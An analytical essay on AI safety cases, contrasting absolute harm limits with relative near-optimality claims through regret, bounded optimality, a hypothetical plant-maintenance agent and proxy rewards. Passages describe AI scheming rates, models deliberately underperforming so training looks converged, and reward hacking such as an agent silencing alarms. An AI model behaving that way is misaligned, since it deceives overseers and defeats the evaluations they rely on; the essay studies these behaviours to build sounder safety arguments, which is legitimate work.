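# Relative Optimality and Absolute Safety Limits in Arguing That an AI System Is Acceptable

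## The two kinds of claim and what a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries have since adopted it too. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now also want to write safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

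The writer of a safety case can make two kinds of claim. An absolute claim is that the probability or amount of harm stays below a stated limit, whatever the alternatives are. A relative claim is that the system is as good as, nearly as good as, or better than something else. Relative claims are often easier to support for AI, because a developer can run two systems side by side without knowing the true rate of harm of either. This does not establish that relative claims are enough for a safety case.

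### What a safety case contains

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, compared the definitions in several industries' standards and reduced them to one: an argument that "a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". The definition includes "acceptably" because zero risk is unattainable, so the writer has to show that the system is safe enough against some notion of tolerable risk. An absolute claim likewise sets a limit rather than promising zero harm. The definition includes "context" because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting, which Kelly illustrates by inviting the reader to argue for the safety of a house brick. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, goes further, arguing that a performance figure for a component is not a safety claim unless it comes with a context of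 use.

Besides the stated use, the case has three parts, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is the data, tests and analyses that establish facts, and the argument is the rule that leads from those facts to the claim. For example, an accident log is evidence for the claim "This machine will cause less than one serious accident in ten years", and the argument has to explain why last year's log is a guide to the next ten years. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of real cases, found that engineers often neglected the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of fault analysis without explaining how it related to safety.

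Other people then try to refute the case's evidence and arguments. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), they do this throughout the life of the system. If counter-evidence undermines an argument that reviewers had accepted, the whole case is open again, and the operator may have to withdraw the system from service. Early on, experts review any assumption that cannot be replaced with evidence. A safety case can validly conclude that a system is not safe enough. All this requires access that people outside AI companies mostly lack. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang observed in August 2026 that no outsider can confirm that the system an inspector tested is the one in use, or that the published transcript is complete.

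Safety engineers expect the argument to rest on a good deal of work. Feakins and colleagues describe a process in which the developer first defines the system's scope and identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The developer removes each hazard if possible, reduces its risk if not, and records the residual risk. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. This work continues from the first design decisions until the system is scrapped.

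Feakins and colleagues find that most of the literature on frontier AI falls short of this, because it concentrates on deployment and on whether testers have found anything wrong by then. They point to aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. A case written only at the end risks becoming a rubber stamp, or "paper safety". The criticism of the published work is fair, though much of that work consists of sketches and templates, and some of it mentions earlier stages.

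One of their examples shows how the two kinds of claim differ. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. This is a relative result, a large improvement on the earlier model. Somebody still has to decide whether a rate under 1 per cent is acceptable in a given use, and Feakins and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no established standards from which to derive such requirements. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in British AI regulation.

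### Policy, comparator and regret

Both kinds of claim concern a policy, a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. In symbols, $a = \pi(s)$: in situation $s$ the policy $\pi$ picks action $a$. Let $H(\pi)$ be the expected harm in a year when the system follows $\pi$ in its stated use. With $L$ for the limit, an absolute claim is

$$H(\pi) \le L.$$

A relative claim needs a comparator, the policy, program, product or model that it measures the system against. With $\pi_c$ for the comparator and $\varepsilon$ for the shortfall that the claim allows, a relative claim about harm is

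$$H(\pi) \le H(\pi_c) + \varepsilon.$$

In a "no worse than" claim, $\varepsilon$ is zero. In a "near-optimal" claim, the comparator is the best policy in some class $\Pi$, so $\pi_c = \arg\min_{\pi' \in \Pi} H(\pi')$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small stated value.

Regret is how much worse a system does than its comparator, usually summed over all its decisions. If $\ell_t$ is the loss at decision $t$ and there are $T$ decisions, then

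$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_c).$$

*A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) defines regret in this way against a single fixed choice, which may be the best in hindsight. Much of the theory is about finding algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average gap per decision shrinks towards zero. In a foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains that such a guarantee means the learner's average loss approaches the comparator's. If the comparator's loss is high, the learner's will be high too. Low total regret also doesn't rule out a very bad moment. For one control problem, *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves that regret can grow arbitrarily slowly while the worst-case peak has no bound.

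Some guarantees use a ratio instead of a difference. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022) defines the competitive ratio as the worst-case ratio of the learner's cost to the lowest cost possible with perfect foreknowledge. Ratio and difference guarantees sound similar, but the choice between them can matter a good deal when the comparator is nearly harmless.

### A maintenance agent

Suppose an AI agent looks after the machinery of a large plant and takes 1,000,000 maintenance actions a year. The best policy its compute allows would cause 5 serious accidents a year, and the agent causes 5.2. The safety limit is 0.1 a year, or one serious accident in ten years.

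The agent causes 5.2 accidents a year, 4 per cent more than the best comparator. Its regret is 0.2 accidents a year, or one extra accident for every five million actions, so a developer could fairly call it near-optimal. But its accident rate is 52 times the limit of 0.1 a year. Better training would hardly help, because an agent with no regret would still cause 5 accidents a year, 50 times the limit. Even if the comparator caused no accidents, a regret of 0.2 would put the agent at twice the limit. A guarantee of "at most 4 per cent more accidents than the comparator" would avoid that problem, but it ensures that the agent meets the limit only if the comparator causes fewer than about 0.096 accidents a year.

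Exposure, the number and kind of occasions on which a system could cause harm, can change whether the system meets an absolute limit without changing how close it is to the best. If the plant grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the agent is still within 4 per cent of the best but causes 52 accidents a year. To bring the agent under the limit by reducing exposure alone, the operator would have to cut its work to about 19,000 actions a year.

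The example favours the relative claim in one respect, because it measures the agent only by accidents. Most real scores mix harm with useful work. If the agent earns one point for each action and loses 1,000 for each accident, the best policy scores 995,000. An agent that caused 15 accidents, three times as many as the best policy, would score 985,000, only about 1 per cent below the best.

A system can also be far from optimal and still meet the absolute limit. Suppose a simple program may only top up lubricant on machines that are already switched off, while a human crew does the rest of the maintenance. The program causes 0.02 accidents a year, four times the 0.005 that the best policy for the same job and hardware would cause. That is still only a fifth of the limit, because the program can do so little. Lee and colleagues classify claims of this type as capability-limited, and one of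 their examples, a system that cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment, would suit the plant. The safety case for such a system doesn't need to show how close the system comes to optimal.

### Three relative claims that people run together

A developer who says that "nothing better exists" can mean several things, depending on what the system is compared with. The developer may mean that the system is nearly as good as the best program its machine could run. Theorists call this standard bounded optimality, and that best program may be a mathematical ideal that nobody has built. The claim may instead be that the system is no worse than a reference system, which is an existing system whose risk people already accept. Or it may be that the system is safer than its rivals on the market, even if nobody has judged their risk acceptable.

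All three can differ in the same plant. Suppose the leading rival agent would cause 9 serious accidents a year there, while the human crew that previously did the work, with the regulator's approval, caused 0.08 a year.

| Comparator | Its accidents a year | The agent's 5.2 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the compute | 5 | 4 per cent more |
| Leading rival agent | 9 | 42 per cent fewer |
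| Accepted human crew | 0.08 | 65 times as many |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this agent as close to the theoretical optimum and much safer than its competitors. Only the comparison with the crew reveals the problem, because the crew's own record is under the limit.

Writers of AI safety cases often don't state whether the comparator is itself safe enough. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and found that comparative claims frequently lack a numerical threshold and rest on a baseline whose own assurance status is undefined. One of the sample arguments in their paper has the same gap. It compares a new language model with widely used ones, finds it equal or better on safety benchmarks, and concludes that it is safe and acceptable. That conclusion follows only if the widely used models are themselves safe enough for the use in question.

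Established practice tends to require both kinds of claim. Kelly's sample argument for a new car braking system has a comparative branch, which claims that the system is safer than existing brakes and which the engineers cannot complete until they have defined the baseline. It also has a branch on compliance with standards and a branch on hazards, which includes a numerical limit on the yearly probability of catastrophic failure. The Ministry of Defence guidance requires every identified risk to be tolerable and also "as low as reasonably practicable", which in British practice means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This second test is partly relative, but even a near-optimal agent might fail it, since more compute, a mechanical interlock or a human signature on risky jobs could all be practicable ways to reduce risk. Its risks would still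 have to be tolerable even if it passed.

Lee and colleagues' worked case also pairs a relative claim with an absolute one. A pilot system for judging government tenders replaced one of two human reviewers with an AI model. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human-AI pairs were inconsistent in 2.8 per cent of reviews, against 3.0 per cent for two humans, and the acceptance threshold was 5 per cent. The threshold adds an absolute claim only if it applies to the inconsistency rate itself. The paper uses the same symbol for that rate and for the difference between the two rates, and a cap on the difference would be a second relative claim. Two reviewers can also agree on a bad score, so a low inconsistency rate doesn't show that the scores are correct.

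A proof of near-optimality would be a deductive argument, which ASEMS Online ranks above inference from samples and expert judgement. But that ranking concerns how firmly the premises support the conclusion, and the conclusion here is $H(\pi) \le H(\pi_c) + \varepsilon$. To conclude that $H(\pi) \le L$, someone also has to show that $H(\pi_c) + \varepsilon \le L$, meaning that the comparator is safe enough to leave room for the shortfall $\varepsilon$. This is false for the maintenance agent, but it may be true for other systems, or a developer may be able to make it true by restricting what the system can do or choosing a different comparator. Which added premises would turn a relative claim into an absolute one, and which of those premises can be supported with evidence?

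## Stating and proving that a system is near-best for its compute

The maintenance agent counted as near-optimal because the best policy for its compute was assumed to cause 5 accidents a year. A real developer has to define "best for its compute" precisely enough for a reviewer to check, and then find evidence about the best program, which probably nobody has written.

### Defining the best program for a machine

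In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian gave a precise definition of a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the best of all the programs its machine can run. They wanted to replace the older ideal of perfect rationality, under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real agent can do that outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it would lose every tournament game on the clock. They therefore applied the standard of optimality to programs instead of actions.

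Let $M$ be the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be a class of environments, in which environment $E$ has probability $p(E)$, and let $U$ be a utility function that scores the whole history of what happens. Write $V(l, M, E)$ for the score when program $l$ runs on $M$ in environment $E$. The value of the program is its average score over the class, with each environment weighted by its probability:

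$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = p(E_1)\,V(l, M, E_1) + p(E_2)\,V(l, M, E_2) + \cdots$$

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value,

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

A program $l$ is near-optimal if $V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \le \varepsilon$. If utility is the negative of the number of accidents, near-optimality is the relative claim about harm, with the best program, $l_{\text{opt}}$, as the comparator.

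Some program always meets this standard, but it can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian mention a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. At least one of these programs must be the best at tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not say which.

The arguer has to fix four things, and a change to any of them can change which program is best.

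| Quantity | Symbol | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $M$ | The processor, its memory and the time allowed for each action |
| Program class | $\mathcal{L}_M$ | Every program the processor can run, or only neural networks of one design |
| Environments | $\mathbf{E}$ and $p$ | The plant's equipment, faults and weather, and how often each occurs |
| Utility | $U$ | Accidents alone, or accidents weighed against work done |

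The word "compute" is ambiguous here. In the definition, $M$ is the machine that runs the agent. Learning takes place beforehand, outside the agent, and the compute it uses doesn't count. But when AI companies discuss a model's compute, they often mean the compute used to train it. For a claim about training compute, the comparator is the best model that any training method could have produced with the same amount of compute. Evidence for one claim does not establish the other, because a small model might be close to the best that its chip can run even if its training was very wasteful.

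### The mail sorter and the speed-up factor

Russell and Subramanian illustrated the definition with a simulated mail sorter, which sorts letters into bins by postcode. The machine can run several neural networks one after another. When the next letter arrives, it must use the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or reject the current letter if none has. There were 40 networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and the slower ones were more accurate. A correctly sorted letter scored 1 and a misdirected one 0.

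The real sorter behind the example used a single network on a chip. In the simulation, when letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network without extra hardware. An engineer could have proved that a network was the best of all single networks and still have missed that improvement, because the program class was too narrow. The environments also matter, because if letters arrive on a known timetable, the most accurate single network that finishes in time is optimal.

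Exact bounded optimality is hard to establish for more complicated programs, so the paper also defines a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. It follows the practice in computer science of ignoring constant factors in running time. A program $l$ has the property if, on a machine $k$ times as fast, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine:

$$\exists k \;\; \forall l' \quad V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E}).$$

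This is the average-case version. Russell and Subramanian mostly use a worst-case version, which applies only to environments above some level of complexity.

The weaker property lets a designer write a single program for all patterns of deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of one second, then for two seconds, then four, then eight, until time runs out. A universal mail sorter built this way, running on a machine four times as fast, had higher throughput and accuracy than the programs tailored to each pattern of arrivals.

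But the operator has only the original machine, and a smaller example in the paper shows how much worse the universal program can do there. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline falls at random within ten seconds. The best program runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, for an average score of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The universal program runs the 2-second procedure twice and then starts the 7-second one. It scores about 0.55 on the fast machine, but on the original machine the last procedure can't finish in time and the program scores 0.16, which is 36 per cent below the best.

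So a program can satisfy the definition with $k = 4$ and still fall well short of the best program on the hardware that exists. Russell and Subramanian would be happy with such a program "unless $k$ were enormous", which is reasonable for a theory of program design. But the writer of a safety case would have to state $k$ and measure how much extra harm results from not having the faster machine.

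### Choosing the environments

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a developer who claims optimality in all environments, to avoid arguing about them, can end up with an empty claim. The paper studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had proposed earlier. AIXI takes into account every computable environment, roughly any world that a computer program could simulate. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

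Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class. If a rival does better than a policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some shared history. We can construct another environment that replays this history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as $\pi$ does and nothing to an agent that acts otherwise. The policy $\pi$ does better there, so the rival is not at least as good in every environment. The constructed environment is computable, so it belongs to the class. A maintenance agent that opened valves at random would therefore be Pareto optimal, and so would one that did nothing. The constructed environment needs only finitely many states, so the result also holds in some smaller classes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point that nobody would want to be driven by AIXI, even though a purpose-built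 driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

Bounded optimality avoids this result by averaging over environments, but which policy is best then depends on how the environments are weighted. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI gets its weights from a prior, its initial degree of belief in each environment. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any small $\varepsilon$, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice as long as its expected reward stays above $\varepsilon$. The prior puts most of its weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows $\pi$ but never gives reward again once it deviates. The agent expects at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from deviating, which is less than it expects from following $\pi$. Because it never deviates, it never sees evidence against its belief. In one of their examples,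 an agent that is optimal under such a prior predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Leike and Hutter call these priors unnatural, and no sensible developer would choose one, but ordinary uncertainty about the weights can still decide which program is best. Suppose the maintenance agent's memory has room for only one of two programs. Program A scores 100 on a dry day and 0 when the plant floods, while program B scores 99 on a dry day and 100 in a flood. If the plant floods on 0.1 per cent of days, A averages 99.9 and B about 99.0, so A is the bounded-optimal program even though it fails in every flood. If the plant floods on 2 per cent of days, A averages 98 and B still averages about 99.0. B is better whenever floods occur on more than one day in 101. A developer who claims that A is optimal therefore needs evidence about how often the plant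 floods, even if the agent never encountered a flood in training.

A class can also be too narrow. If the environments are a fixed list of test questions, the best program is a table of the answers.

Leike and Hutter went through several notions of optimality and found a problem with each of them in the class of all computable environments.

| Notion | What the policy has to do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
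| Optimal in the true environment | Get the highest value in the environment it is actually in | The designer has to know that environment in advance |
| Pareto optimal | Have no rival that is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Bayes-optimal | Get the highest average value under a prior | The answer depends on the prior |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | Close the gap to the best policy in every environment | No policy can do it |
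| Weakly asymptotically optimal | Close that gap on average over time | A policy can do it by entering a trap |

In the last case, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has wrecked the plant beyond repair, it does as well from then on as any policy could, so its gap is zero. Leike and Hutter also found that their example of a weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to explore even when it expects doing so to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

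The problems ease in environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other. In these environments, Bayes-optimal agents that look far enough ahead approach the best policy. A safety case can use that result, but the writer then has to show that the plant is such an environment.

### Proving a ceiling

A developer can prove that a system is near-optimal without finding the best program, by proving that no program can score above some ceiling and then measuring how close the system comes to it.

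For convex problems this is routine. These are, roughly, problems without false summits, in which a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Suppose a planner schedules $x$ pump inspections, worth 3 points each, and $y$ valve inspections, worth 2 points each. The crew can carry out 100 inspections, so $x + y \le 100$. A pump inspection takes two hours of crane time and a valve inspection one, and the crane is free for 150 hours, so $2x + y \le 150$. Adding the two constraints gives

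$$3x + 2y \le 250.$$

No schedule can score more than 250. A planner that chooses 48 pumps and 50 valves scores 244, so it is within 6 points, or 2.4 per cent, of the best. Mathematicians call the difference between such a ceiling and the score achieved the duality gap, because finding the lowest ceiling is itself an optimisation problem, the "dual" of the original. In well-behaved convex problems the lowest ceiling equals the best possible score, so further calculation can shrink the gap to zero. A reviewer can check the certificate here by adding two lines, without trusting the planner.

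Russell and Subramanian proved a bound on the shortfall of some learned programs. As in the mail sorter, the program is a sequence of procedures, but a learning algorithm now supplies them and estimates the quality of each. Suppose every learned procedure is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the best procedure with the same running time, and every quality estimate is within $\varepsilon_q$ of the truth. If the builder knew the ideal running times and used the learned procedures in those slots, the loss would be at most $\varepsilon_1$, because the value of a sequence is a weighted average of its procedures' qualities. In fact the builder picks whichever sequence looks best on the estimates. These can make the chosen sequence look better than it is by $\varepsilon_q$ and a better sequence look worse by the same amount. The total shortfall therefore satisfies

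$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \le \varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

For each procedure, the learning bound may fail with probability $\delta$ and the quality estimate with probability $\delta_q$. If the optimal program has $m$ procedures, the result holds with probability greater than $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$.

For example, with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_q = 0.005$, the learned mail sorter would lose at most 0.02 points a letter. With five procedures and failure probabilities of 0.001 each, this bound would hold with more than 99 per cent probability. The standard Hoeffding bound from statistics implies that estimating one network's accuracy to within 0.005, with a failure probability of 0.001, takes about 152,000 letters. A post office may be able to collect that many, but a guarantee that allows a shortfall of 2 in 100 would be useless for serious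 accidents at the plant, where the limit is one accident in ten million actions.

The theorem also has demanding premises. The procedures must come from a class in which a learning algorithm can reliably find a near-best one, and the environment must not change. Russell and Subramanian considered the second condition too restrictive, since an agent that learns may alter the situations it later meets. They also acknowledged that they had dealt with "only very simple agents".

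For a large trained network, nobody knows a useful ceiling of this kind. Its score is not a convex function of its billions of weights, so a training run that has stopped improving may have reached only a local maximum. The developer can always use a trivial ceiling, since no agent can cause fewer than zero accidents. The developer can then conclude that the maintenance agent is within 5.2 accidents a year of the best, but not how much better another program could be. The trivial ceiling would help if the agent's accident rate were below 0.1 a year, but then the developer would have established the absolute claim directly and would not need the argument from optimality.

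### Comparing the system with other systems

Without a ceiling, the developer has to compare the system with other programs. If someone finds a better program, the system falls short of the best by at least the difference between the two. If no one does, that is evidence that the shortfall is small, but its strength depends on how hard people looked and in which directions.

One option is to give the same method more search or training. If ten times the training cut the agent's accidents only from 5.2 to 5.1 a year, the method would appear to be near its limit. *The Sweet Lesson*, a post about safety methods that improve with compute, reports a suggestion by Irving, a researcher on AI debate, for dividing the work. Theorists work out what a training procedure would produce in the ideal limit, and experimenters check whether the theory's conditions hold, including whether learning has converged.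 This division is sensible, but convergence only shows that one procedure has stopped improving, and a different procedure might do much better with the same resources.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's history of pretraining loss for its Claude models. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Anyone who looked only at pretraining loss would have concluded that these models had stopped improving. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The models' evaluation set-ups differed, so small gaps in the index may mean little.

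Training can also level off because the model is deliberately performing below its ability. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour that a model tries. If the model never tries its best actions, more of the same training won't bring them out, and the learning curve will look as flat as it would at a true limit. Some safety arguments, such as a proposed safety case based on debate between AI models, assume that training has come close to its optimum. For these arguments, the developer has to measure the shortfall and cannot assume that training has removed it.

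A developer can test for unused ability by training a copy of the model directly on examples of good solutions. If the copy does much better on new tasks of the same kind, the original model was probably not using all of its ability. If it doesn't, the model may have reached its limit, or the examples may have been too few or too poor. The developer can also compare the model with human experts or separately trained models on the same tasks. Both tests need to measure performance on rare and dangerous tasks separately, because a model that performed below its ability only on those tasks could have a tiny average shortfall and still cause most of the accidents that a better policy would avoid.

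The remaining comparison, with the best known method, is the easiest for a reviewer to understand and often the only practical one. But well-informed people have been wrong about how good that method was. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two examples from language models. The switch in 2017 and 2018 from LSTMs, an older network design, to the Transformer made a huge difference, which grew with scale. Developers' training settings were otherwise roughly optimal, apart from one mistake in how they scaled up their models, which researchers corrected only in 2022. A developer in 2021 could therefore have followed the best published advice exactly and still wasted compute.

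### How quickly the comparison goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one estimate of how fast the best known methods improve. It puts models and benchmarks on a single scale by fitting a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In this curve, a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The paper then combines the capability trend with data on training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. In its summary of the same title, the research group Epoch AI reports that the training compute developers need to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

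At that rate, a developer can match last year's best result with a sixth of the compute. If reaching the result took $C_0$ operations at first, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 6^{-t}.$$

Suppose a developer claims that no known method can match the system's performance with 10 per cent less training compute. If progress is smooth, the claim becomes false after about three weeks.

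Estimates of the rate vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year for pretraining from 2012 to 2023, and gives its own estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute for the same result after six months | After a year | Time until a 10 per cent margin is gone |
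|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 58 per cent | 33 per cent | 35 days |
| 6 times | 41 per cent | 17 per cent | 21 days |
| 16 times | 25 per cent | 6 per cent | 14 days |
| 60 times | 13 per cent | 2 per cent | 9 days |

The higher figures probably don't apply to a system whose methods were already near the best known. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, objected that they depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Later models could match these two with much less compute because the earlier methods had been inefficient. Shah expected that without the two models, the analysis would give results similar to those of earlier work. For a claim of near-optimality, the relevant rate is how quickly developers improve on the most efficient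 methods, so three- to sixfold is the better guide.

Even then, the average may not suit a particular system. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A small model for one plant might therefore go out of date more slowly than a frontier model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as software progress, so the arguer has to say whether the comparator may use data that the developer doesn't have. The sixfold estimate concerns benchmark scores, so the developer would have to investigate separately how fast the best achievable accident rate falls for the plant.

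Statements from Anthropic support the view that methods are improving quickly. Kaplan, its chief science officer, attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, and says that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their data. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret, so even a leading developer may not know the best existing method.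 An honest claim would be about the best method that the developer knows of and has tested.

The best possible program, $l_{\text{opt}}$, by contrast, is fixed once the arguer has fixed the machine, programs, environments and utility, so a better algorithm doesn't change it. A discovery can only show that earlier systems were further from it than people thought. If a new method matches last year's best model with a sixth of the training compute, and beats it with the same amount, then last year's model was not the best possible for its training compute. As long as such progress continues, developers have good reason to doubt that current frontier models are close to the best possible for their training compute.

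A reviewer could check a claim about the maintenance agent such as "On 5 December 2026, on this processor and in this plant, the agent causes at most 4 per cent more serious accidents than the best method we have tested." If someone then finds a method that causes only 3 accidents a year, the agent's excess over the best method rises from 4 to 73 per cent. The plant is as dangerous as before, because the agent still causes 5.2 accidents a year.

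## Checking that the measured goal is the intended goal

To claim that the maintenance agent causes at most 4 per cent more serious accidents than the best tested method, a developer has to count serious accidents correctly. In practice, developers train and score agents on a proxy, a measured goal that may differ from the intended one. Five accidents in a million actions are too few to learn from, so this developer might reward the agent for low vibration readings, few alarms and good marks from an inspector. Any proof that the agent is near-optimal would then apply to those measures rather than to serious accidents.

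*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general problem as one of compression, in which training reduces a rich set of values to a single number or a pass/fail check. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in ways that defeat the intended goal. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 proof in economics that workers with several tasks shift effort towards those that are easy to measure. The paper argues that some reward hacking is unavoidable whenever the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. Even if that is right, a safety case can allow for a gap between the measured and intended goals if the writer can show that it is small enough.

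### How a guarantee on the proxy carries over

In the most favourable case, the proxy is nearly right about every action in every situation. Let $R(s,a)$ be the intended reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat{R}(s,a)$ the proxy reward. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy as

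$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits discounted. For every policy, these counts add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose the two rewards never differ by more than $d$. Then switching from one to the other changes the value of any policy by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi$ be the trained policy, within $\varepsilon$ of the best on the proxy, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy on the intended reward. It follows that

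$$J_R(\pi^*) \le J_{\hat{R}}(\pi^*) + \frac{d}{1-\gamma} \le J_{\hat{R}}(\pi) + \varepsilon + \frac{d}{1-\gamma} \le J_R(\pi) + \varepsilon + \frac{2d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first and last steps swap one reward for the other, and the middle step uses the fact that the trained policy is near-optimal on the proxy. The trained policy is therefore within $\varepsilon + 2d/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal on the intended goal.

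With rewards between 0 and 1, $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra term is $0.02/0.01 = 2$, out of a maximum value of 100. The factor of 2 appears because the proxy can overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one, as the quality estimates could in the mail sorter. No smaller bound would hold in general. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 0.50 and 0.52, and the proxy reward is 0.51 for both. An agent that always takes the worse action is optimal on the proxy, but it loses 0.02 in true reward per step, which is a discounted total of 2.

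Limiting serious accidents requires far more precision than that. Suppose the proxy estimates each action's chance of causing an accident, with an error of at most $d$. Over a year of $n$ undiscounted actions, the extra term is $2dn$. With a million actions, it stays within the plant's limit of 0.1 accidents a year only if $d$ is at most 0.00000005, or one in twenty million. Even then, the error alone could use up the whole limit, leaving no room for the accidents that the best policy causes.

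### Why low average error is not enough

Developers rarely know the largest error of a learned reward. They usually measure its average error on examples like those in the training data. Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that this average can be very low while a policy optimised on the learned reward has high regret on the intended one.

Suppose the maintenance agent has three ways to respond to an alarm.

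| Action | Share of training data | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the machine | 60 per cent | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave it for the next shift | 39.9 per cent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Silence the alarm | 0.1 per cent | 0 | 1 |

The learned reward is exact on 99.9 per cent of the data, and its average error is 0.001. But the agent that maximises it silences every alarm, which is the worst policy available. A reviewer who checked 1,000 random examples from the training data would have a 37 per cent chance of not seeing the faulty case.

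The general theorem works the same way. If a policy has regret of at least $L$ on the intended reward, and the situations and actions it visits make up less than a share $\eta$ of the training data, then some learned reward with an average error below $\eta$ makes that policy optimal. This learned reward gives the maximum to everything the policy visits and matches the intended reward everywhere else. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error on those visits is at most 1, so the average error is below $\eta$. The policy gets the maximum learned reward at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

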